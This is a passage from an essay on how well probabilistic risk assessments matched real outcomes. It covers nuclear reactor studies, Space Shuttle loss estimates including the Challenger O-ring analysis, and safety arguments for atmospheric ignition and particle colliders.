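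Data on human error were sparser, and the NRC study acknowledged that its figures were partly subjective. These figures mattered a good deal. After a large pipe break, for example, operators had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand, and the success of this step depended largely on whether they made a mistake. Almost thirty years later, Apostolakis still listed human errors that make an accident worse among the things PRA handled badly, along with software faults and the effects of a poor safety culture. He added that PRA leaves out the ingenuity of operators, who often rescue a plant by unusual means.

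Estimates for the rarest failures depended most on judgement. The team put the frequency of a large pipe break at one in 10,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten, and this estimate accounted for most of the uncertainty in the sequences that followed from such a break. For a rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core, which emergency cooling could not compensate for, the team used one in 10 million a year. It noted that the true figure would have to be about 100 times higher to affect the total. But ruling out even that higher rate, one in 100,000, would take some 300,000 vessel-years without a rupture. The team counted fewer than 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and naval experience, so it had to rely on evidence from other kinds of pressure vessel.

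The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, criticised these inputs in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000). It objected that PRAs treated reactor vessels as unbreakable, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close, and that they assumed workers made fewer mistakes than they actually did.

### Asking experts how often pipes break

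In the 2000s the NRC considered relaxing a rule that emergency cooling must cope with a complete break of the largest pipe in the system. It needed to know how often pipes of each size break, so it used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how it did this.

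The organisers first tested the procedure in a pilot, then chose a panel and trained its members to estimate probabilities. The panel agreed on what could make a pipe fail, and some members worked out reference cases from operating records and models of how cracks grow. Each expert then individually answered questions covering six sizes of break and three periods in a plant's life, giving a range as well as a central value. The analysts also tested how the results would change if the experts' ranges were too narrow.

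The experts largely agreed on which causes mattered but agreed much less on the numbers. As a result, the group estimate depended more on the method of averaging than on any other choice the analysts tested. The geometric average was close to the middle expert's estimate and broadly matched operating experience and earlier estimates. The ordinary average was significantly higher.

To see why, suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a break at one in 10 million, one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The geometric average is one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 4,500, or 22 times higher, and nine-tenths of it comes from the most pessimistic expert. The geometric average therefore understates a serious danger if that expert is right, while using the ordinary average means that one person largely sets the safety rules, even if that person is wrong.

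Operating experience can settle this for small leaks, which do occur, but hardly for the largest pipes, which have never broken in a commercial water-cooled reactor. The NRC did not recommend a single set of figures for general use and told analysts to consider the purpose of each application. When the NRC staff worked on the agency's own rule, they looked at the results of all the methods. Some other elicitation procedures give more weight to experts who have scored well on questions with known answers.

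### The Lewis review

The *Reactor Safety Study* was controversial as soon as it appeared, and in 1977 the NRC had it reviewed by a group of seven that was led by the physicist Harold Lewis and included earlier critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and called the study an honest effort, but they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

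The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study could not allow for operators who improvise, as those at Browns Ferry had done, and it often used the cautious assumptions customary in regulation. Both made the risk look too high. But it might also have missed some kinds of accident, and it dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which made the risk look too low. The reviewers saw no way to tell which errors were larger.

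They were more definite about the study's margins of error, which they called "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed sparse data, the treatment of failures with a common cause, and faulty statistics. Interviewed on television for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

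The reviewers accepted judgement in principle. They pointed out that the final betting odds on a horse race are subjective, yet match the results remarkably well over many races. But bettors see the result within minutes and can learn from it, an advantage that nobody estimating the chance of a core melt had. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below what experience alone could show.

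The review also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly, and said its executive summary had lent itself to misuse. That summary gave 100 reactors together the same chance as meteorites of killing 1,000 people in a year, one in a million, but it counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. In response to the review, the NRC announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk, as quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

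The electricity industry's research institute (EPRI) had also reviewed the study, more favourably. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. It still judged the study's error bars too small, by a factor of 13. The firm was not a neutral judge, since it had worked on the study's data and fault trees. Dividing the core-melt estimate by 12 would give about one in 240,000 reactor-years, which is hard to reconcile with later events.

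### The accidents that followed

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with large commercial reactors. The study's central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 1.5% chance of a core melt in that time, and its upper bound implied about 9%. The accident was therefore evidence that the central estimate was too low, although a single event gives little indication of how far.

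A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. If one in 20,000 were right everywhere, the expected number of core melts would be one. The comparison looks different depending on what one counts:

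| What is counted | Number | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents, United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The first row treats the three Fukushima reactors as separate pieces of evidence, although one tsunami disabled them all, so its 0.4% overstates the case against the study. Counting cores is still the right way to estimate the chance that a particular reactor will melt down, but the worldwide frequency of such disasters is better estimated by counting accidents.

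Analysts also disagree about which reactors belong in the reference class. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was very different, so it is reasonable to leave it out when testing the study, but less reasonable when forecasting for the whole world. The table also omits partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, which would raise the observed rate. Dismissing each accident as a special case would lower it. *Your Book Review* warns against doing this with Fukushima, arguing that rare extreme events account for most of the danger.

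The same review also reports that the rate of smaller mishaps at nuclear plants fell more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It credits PRA, but training, equipment and inspection changed in the same years, so the cause is uncertain. If the risk of a core melt fell too, the historical average overstates today's danger.

On each count in the table, the observed rate is three to five times the study's central estimate but within its upper bound. The American record alone is too short to show that the study was wrong. The experts' figure of one in a million was much less accurate. It implied about 0.02 major accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, but Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity. The experts had American plants in mind, but their estimate was probably still far too low. In Proske's comparison of many published calculations, reactors were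 the only item that failed slightly more often than calculated.

Designers of new reactors now report much lower risks than Rasmussen did, and some critics think the gap between calculation and reality has widened. In *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Duffey (2024) estimated the chance of core damage from a long loss of power and cooling. He used records of severe power losses from floods, storms, fires and other causes instead of failure rates for generic parts. His estimate was 2 to 200 times higher than the figures in recent licence applications. A plant with an official risk of one in a million a year would then have a true risk of between one in 500,000 and one in 5,000. The upper end is close to the historical rate, but the range is very wide, and Duffey calls his figure an order-of-magnitude estimate that does not apply to any specific design. He also assumes that power losses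 outside the nuclear industry are a fair guide to those at reactors. As with bridges, supporting a figure of one in a million would take three million accident-free years, so operating experience cannot settle the question soon.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that PRA must always be too optimistic, because it cannot include types of failure that nobody has discovered. Such omissions do lower the estimate, but cautious assumptions elsewhere may raise it by more, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out, so the total is not always too low. The record so far suggests that for core melts the cautious assumptions did not outweigh the omissions.

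### Ranking weaknesses

Apostolakis thinks critics of the numbers miss the purpose of PRA, which is to find out how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention first. When he wrote in 2003, the NRC used PRA only alongside its traditional safety rules, such as requiring several layers of protection.

The study's most useful results support him. The two valves in the table above separated pipes at 2,250 pounds per square inch from pipes built for 600. If both valves failed, the weaker pipes would burst outside the containment building, giving radioactivity a direct path to the open air. Traditional safety analysis had missed this. The failure made up a small part of the total risk of a core melt but a large part of the risk of a major release. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely. According to Lewis and colleagues, the problem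 had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978.

The study also showed that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied designers. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities accordingly. Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators made worse. According to the NRC history, the accident rescued the study from irrelevance.

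If every probability in the study were ten times too low, the total would be far too low, but small breaks would still rank first. A ranking can still be wrong, though, if the analysts left out or dismissed a cause. Rasmussen's team judged the risk from tidal waves at American coastal plants to be negligible. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators, much as in the earlier example of the flooded basement. The plant's owner had considered building a higher sea wall and decided against it.

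Safety margins offer some protection even against faults that nobody has foreseen. When a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down unexpectedly in December 1995, three of its 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom of the core. Wortman and Kee report that investigators traced this to fuel assemblies that had become prone to buckling after exposure to radiation, a fault that no risk assessment had included. The reactor still shut down safely because its designers had given the rods more capacity to stop the reaction than was needed.

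## The Space Shuttle: one risk, estimates a thousand times apart

The central estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study* was probably a few times too low. People working on the Space Shuttle programme, whose reusable craft carried American astronauts from 1981 to 2011, gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a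 Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

### How NASA arrived at 1 in 100,000

The managers did not calculate their figure. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing in March 1986 that one booster failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective" the agency had reached by engineering judgement, and that the boosters met it (*NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, Los Angeles Times). *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) confirms that NASA's experts gave this figure for a booster without formal analysis.

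The managers' figures are also inconsistent with each other. They gave the same probability, 1 in 100,000, for the failure of one booster, the failure of the main engines and the loss of the whole Shuttle. At that rate, two boosters and a set of engines give a risk of 3 in 100,000, before counting anything else that could destroy the craft. This threefold discrepancy is small compared with the thousandfold difference between the estimates, but anyone who had calculated the total from its parts would have noticed it.

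Feynman also quotes a 1985 safety analysis in which NASA argued that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He asks whether this means the chance is close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA had some reason to distrust calculations. During the Apollo programme of the 1960s, its analysts had put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency's administrator stopped the work for fear that such numbers would do irreparable harm. Apollo then reached the Moon without losing anyone in space, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the launch pad.

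Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the Apollo analysts had used a cautious value for each subsystem instead of a best estimate. The caution compounds when the values are combined. If a spacecraft has 100 essential parts and each fails on one flight in 1,000, it succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously assumes that each part fails on 3 flights in 100 will report a chance of success below 5%.

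Silveira told the hearing that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". NASA could have replaced the cautious values with realistic ones. Jones argues that giving up on risk analysis led to both Shuttle disasters, because designers put the crew beside the rockets and left out an escape system without calculating how much danger this added.

### The record of earlier rockets

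Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because the count included the first few flights of new designs, when many faults come to light, Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, the risk of booster failure per flight was double these figures.

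NASA had seen similar numbers years before the accident. It needed a risk analysis in the early 1980s because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, who relies on Bell and Esch's magazine article *The Space Shuttle* (1989), the first study found a past failure rate of about 1 in 40 for boosters. NASA set this figure aside and used 1 in 1,000 instead, and sometimes 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgement.

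A review for the Air Force objected that the analysts had collected data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". It estimated a failure rate of around 1 in 100 from the boosters' track record. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own safety analysis and estimated a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the type of booster failure that later destroyed *Challenger*.

NASA also told outside analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that early studies that did so put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in several thousand. These estimates looked calculated, but they depended on a number that NASA, the studies' sponsor, had supplied.

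The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, which advised the White House on launches with radioactive cargo, used records of 1,903 past launches to estimate the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Silveira replied that the calculation ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. The objection was fair, because records of older, uncrewed rockets may well overstate the risk of a newer one. Estimates based on such records ranged from 1 in 25 to 1 in 1,000, depending on which rockets the analysts counted and how much improvement they allowed for.

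But even the lowest of these estimates was a hundred times NASA's. To reduce the failure rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000, better design would have to prevent all but one in every 4,000 failures, and NASA offered no evidence of such an improvement. The panel and NASA had apparently not settled the matter when *Challenger* was lost.

### What the engineers thought

Feynman gathered some of the engineers' views in informal interviews, so their 1 in 100 is a rough summary of opinions. He used the main engines to show how test data could support such a figure. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came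 to one surprise per engine in 500 missions. The Shuttle had three engines and could survive some engine failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum risk per flight from unknown engine faults. Known faults that engineers had not yet fixed added to that risk.

The engineers disagreed widely about the risk from these engines. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000, which was closer to Rocketdyne's estimate than Marshall's was. The disagreement was therefore not simply between engineers who knew the risk and managers who did not.

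### What the O-ring data could have shown

Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each booster joint. The temperature on the morning of the launch was 31°F, just below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had warned the night before that the cold might stop the rings from sealing, but could not prove it.

Inspectors had found heat damage to the rings in the relevant joints after seven of the 23 earlier flights with usable data, at launch temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The 16 flights without damage all launched at 66°F or above. Damage therefore occurred on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. The seven flights with damage, taken alone, suggest that temperature hardly mattered, because two rings were damaged on the coldest of them and two on the warmest. A teaching note from the University of Waterloo uses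 the episode to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all 23 flights. They used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with a measured quantity. Each flight had six of these joints, which makes 138 joints, nine of them with damage. If *p* is the chance of damage to the first ring in a joint and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the curve that fits best is

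ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

This gives a *p* of about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature of the *Challenger* launch. An engineer should therefore have expected damage in about five of the six joints on that launch. The estimate for 31°F is very uncertain, because it was 22 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 99%, but even 16% is more than three times the estimate for a launch at 70°F.

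A damaged ring can destroy a Shuttle only if gas also gets past the first ring and then causes the second to fail. The statisticians estimated the probability of each step and put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the average estimate for 31°F rose to at least 16%. The last steps were the weakest part of the calculation, since no second ring had ever failed in flight.

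Dalal and his colleagues knew which part had failed, which made it much easier to choose what to analyse. But Thiokol's engineers had raised the same concern before the launch, and the data already existed. The calculation would have shown that launching that morning was about six times as dangerous as waiting for a warmer day. That difference was enough to justify waiting, even though the calculation would not have shown that disaster was likely.

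### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA redesigned the boosters after the accident. In 2003 it lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged the heat shield on its wing during launch. The final record was two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The table compares several estimates with this record. It includes the first attempt at a full PRA of the Shuttle, which in 1995 gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. The table uses 1 in 3,000 for the early studies that reported "several thousand".

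| Estimated risk per flight | Origin | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | Early studies based on NASA's expert opinions | 0.045 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 230 | 1995 PRA, low end | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 76 | 1995 PRA, high end | 1.8 | 53% |

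The record practically rules out the managers' figure but is much less useful for choosing among the higher estimates. Exactly two losses would have been about as likely with a true risk of 1 in 50 as with one of 1 in 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

An average also hides changes over time. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used their latest PRA, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of earlier missions. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the flights up to *Challenger*, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If that is right, even the engineers' figure was ten times too low when they gave it. With a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights was only about 27%. By then, the analysts knew which hidden faults had caused disasters. The 24 safe flights before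 *Challenger* had shown only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 8.

The 1995 PRA is a fairer test of calculation, because it came before the loss of *Columbia*. NASA then flew about 60 more missions and lost one Shuttle. By the PRA's figures, the chance of at least one loss was between 23% and 55%, so the result was unsurprising. But the analysts already knew about *Challenger*, and they had left out some components and outside hazards.

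Risk analysis had also drawn attention to the type of damage that destroyed *Columbia*. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls that she began studying the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles in 1988 because astronauts and NASA's head of mission safety told her they were worried about them. She and a colleague estimated that the tiles on the Shuttle's underside accounted for about 10% of the total risk, and that 15% of those tiles accounted for 85% of that share. They identified debris from the external fuel tank's insulation as one of the dangers. Foam from the tank later hit the front edge of *Columbia*'s wing, which their study did not cover.

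### Skill or luck

The engineers had better evidence than their managers. They saw the cracked turbine blades and worn seals, and their estimate was close to what the record of earlier boosters implied. But Feynman collected their opinions after *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, which made a risk of 1 in 100,000 very hard to believe. A single loss that early is almost 800 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. The engineers may have held the same view before the accident, but we can't tell from his appendix. The Air Force review is better evidence of foresight, because it estimated a risk of around 1 in 100 for the boosters before the accident.

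Some of the pessimistic estimates were probably too high. No main engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle. If the independent engineer's estimate of 1 or 2 in 100 meant the chance of such a loss per flight, the chance of at least one in 135 flights was 74% to 93%. But engineers improved the engines over the years, so the record doesn't show whether he was wrong in 1986. Two accidents in one programme are also far too few to show that engineers are well calibrated in general.

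### Pressure on the number

NASA needed a low figure because the White House used estimates of accident risk to decide whether missions carrying plutonium could go ahead. Jones adds that the Shuttle, unlike Apollo, was often under threat of cancellation, and that NASA won support by promising frequent and cheap flights. Feynman suggested that managers may have expressed such confidence to reassure the government and secure funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

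The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, favoured something like the second explanation. She first suspected misconduct but concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. In her account, each safe flight with damaged rings made the damage seem more normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Incentives can therefore distort an estimate even if nobody lies, because people under pressure to fly may demand less evidence that a flight is safe than that it is dangerous.

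NASA's treatment of the O-rings fits this account. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which one failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. In written answers published in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA said it saw "one or two" anomalies per flight in parts whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle, and did not consider this unusual.

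Paté-Cornell argues that an estimate of risk should not depend on what the decision maker wants. One sign of such an influence is that the estimate doesn't change when new evidence arrives. The damage to the rings should have raised NASA's estimate for the boosters long before the accident in January 1986, but in March Silveira was still defending 1 in 100,000.

Astronauts had the strongest personal interest in an accurate figure, but they had little information about the boosters. John Young, who commanded the first Shuttle flight, told the House Committee on Science and Technology that his office had not known about the problem with the seals. When he asked about the joints before that flight, the manufacturer told him they would hold even without the seals.

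## Igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders: bounding a catastrophe that has never happened

The Shuttle's flight record, which included the loss of two crews, eventually ruled out the managers' estimate. Nobody can wait for such a record when the feared event would kill everyone. Physicists faced this problem before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and again before two large particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008. But they had well-tested theories about much of what would have to go wrong.

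### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei and heats the air around it to millions of degrees. At high enough temperatures, light nuclei collide so hard that they fuse, which releases more energy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, whether the nitrogen in the air might fuse in this way. If each heated patch of air ignited the next, the reaction could spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb's design, took a train from Berkeley to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory.

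Hans Bethe, an expert on the fusion reactions that power stars, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin did not set out a full argument against ignition until 1946, a year after the first test, in a secret report, LA-602.

They compared how fast nitrogen fusion would heat the air with how fast the heated air would lose energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts in fast fragments, which heat the surrounding gas. Electrons in the hot gas give off X-rays, which escape from the heated region because air is so transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

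Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions. In one version of the calculation, they gave the nuclei the highest fusion rate that their size allowed and ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Because the real gain could not be larger than this exaggerated one, the argument did not require the true fusion rate.

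The margin was thin only at tens of billions of degrees, where the ratio of loss to gain fell to about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein included in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. That is about a thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun and far hotter than any weapon then under consideration could reach. The three physicists also conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had modelled, and called for more work.

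Other researchers did that work. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, a group led by Gregory Breit redid the analysis at Teller's request and reached essentially the same conclusion. Experimenters at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, who had not been told why the data mattered, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem on a computer. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that the lab's physicists again exaggerated the fusion rates and assumed a 375-megaton bomb. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel, who called ignition "completely impossible", also pointed out that stars have contained hot nitrogen for billions of years and astronomers have seen no sign of an unexpectedly fast reaction.

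### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of an interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. People still quote the figure, and a former oil-industry engineer applies it to AI companies in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

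A limit on acceptable risk is a choice, like the bridge engineers' targets, and Compton could have set one without calculating anything. The claim that a calculation then gave a probability just below that limit is doubtful. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which anyone could derive one. When Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

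Compton may not have given Buck the figure. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. A West Virginia archive holds her 1957 outline for a television play, also titled *Atomic Quest*, so she had probably been working from the memoir for some time. Kent thinks Compton did say it, because he apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen the calculations, which would explain why he still took the danger seriously. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's figure.

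Bethe also objected to giving odds at all. Ignition, he wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This is correct as a statement about frequencies. The laws of physics either allow a given bomb to ignite the air or they do not, so in a million identical tests the air would ignite every time or never, not three times. But a physicist in 1945 could still have given a small probability to the argument being wrong. Wiescher and Langanke say that, without measured fusion rates, nobody could then call ignition impossible. Bethe may also have made the matter sound simpler in hindsight. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) had called public concern about such chain reactions "very well taken". Three in a million might have been a reasonable credence, but there is no evidence that anyone calculated it.

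### Castle Bravo: a reaction left out

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Physicists had expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was about 15, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

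The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel to produce material for fusion but had treated the other form of lithium, lithium-7, as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which supplied more fuel. If this reaction accounts for the whole excess over the predicted yield, it contributed nine of the 15 megatons. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test to show that experts in an exact science can get a model badly wrong even when they know that the stakes are high.

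Castle Bravo came from the same laboratory as LA-602, eight years later. If Teller and his colleagues had overlooked something that raised the energy gain by the same factor of 2.5, their margin of 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature would have disappeared. But Bravo's designers tried to predict the yield as accurately as they could, so any reaction they missed made their estimate too low. Teller and his colleagues deliberately overestimated the gain, and no bomb came near the temperature at which their margin was thin.

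### Cosmic rays as a safety test

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, partly to discover unknown physics. Theory alone was therefore a less complete answer to fears about them. The first to cause wide concern was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State, followed by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva.

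Critics raised three possibilities. The vacuum of space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a collision might push it into a lower one, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a third type of quark, which could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Or a collider might make a microscopic black hole that grew.

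The machines' safe operation so far provides little evidence about such risks. Twenty years without a disaster would rule out only annual risks above about 14%, by the same arithmetic as for a bridge that has never collapsed. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that if such collisions could trigger vacuum decay, it would almost certainly have happened already. Others extended the argument to strangelets, which should have destroyed the Moon by now if collisions produced them easily.

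This argument works only if natural collisions are similar enough to those in a collider. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its debris forward fast, so a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and the debris can be slow. A group of physicists including Alvaro De Rújula of CERN considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Newly forming stars would absorb any slow strangelets from these collisions, and a dangerous one would make its star explode. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran. A review for Brookhaven by Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon instead. Its bounds on the risk from ten years of running ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on the reviewers' assumptions about how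 strangelets form and behave.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. Both groups at first misdescribed their own bounds. De Rújula's group wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of two in a billion a year adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew that statement and said that the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets was convincing without the bounds. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

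Kent also multiplied the De Rújula group's ten-year bound, two in 100 million, by a world population of six billion to get 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Multiplying a probability by the number of people who would die is standard in risk analysis, but because the probability here is an upper bound, 120 is only a ceiling on the expected deaths. Kent's criticism is fair when applied to people who said the bound alone was reassuring, but it has less force against someone who also accepts the theoretical arguments.

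In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another weakness. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so all observers live on planets that have survived, however rare survival is. The Earth's long history is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age relative to other planets. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to happen, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case with this weakness, although correcting it produced a smaller upper limit on the risk than the De Rújula group's.

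In a 2008 analysis summarised by Ord and colleagues, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments against danger from black holes at the LHC. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would have to shed their electric charge quickly for those made by the LHC to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and that is unlikely if they cannot evaporate. Even if they could shed their charge quickly, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The paper gave no probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

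### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> is far smaller than the chance that a careful physicist has made a mistake. Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

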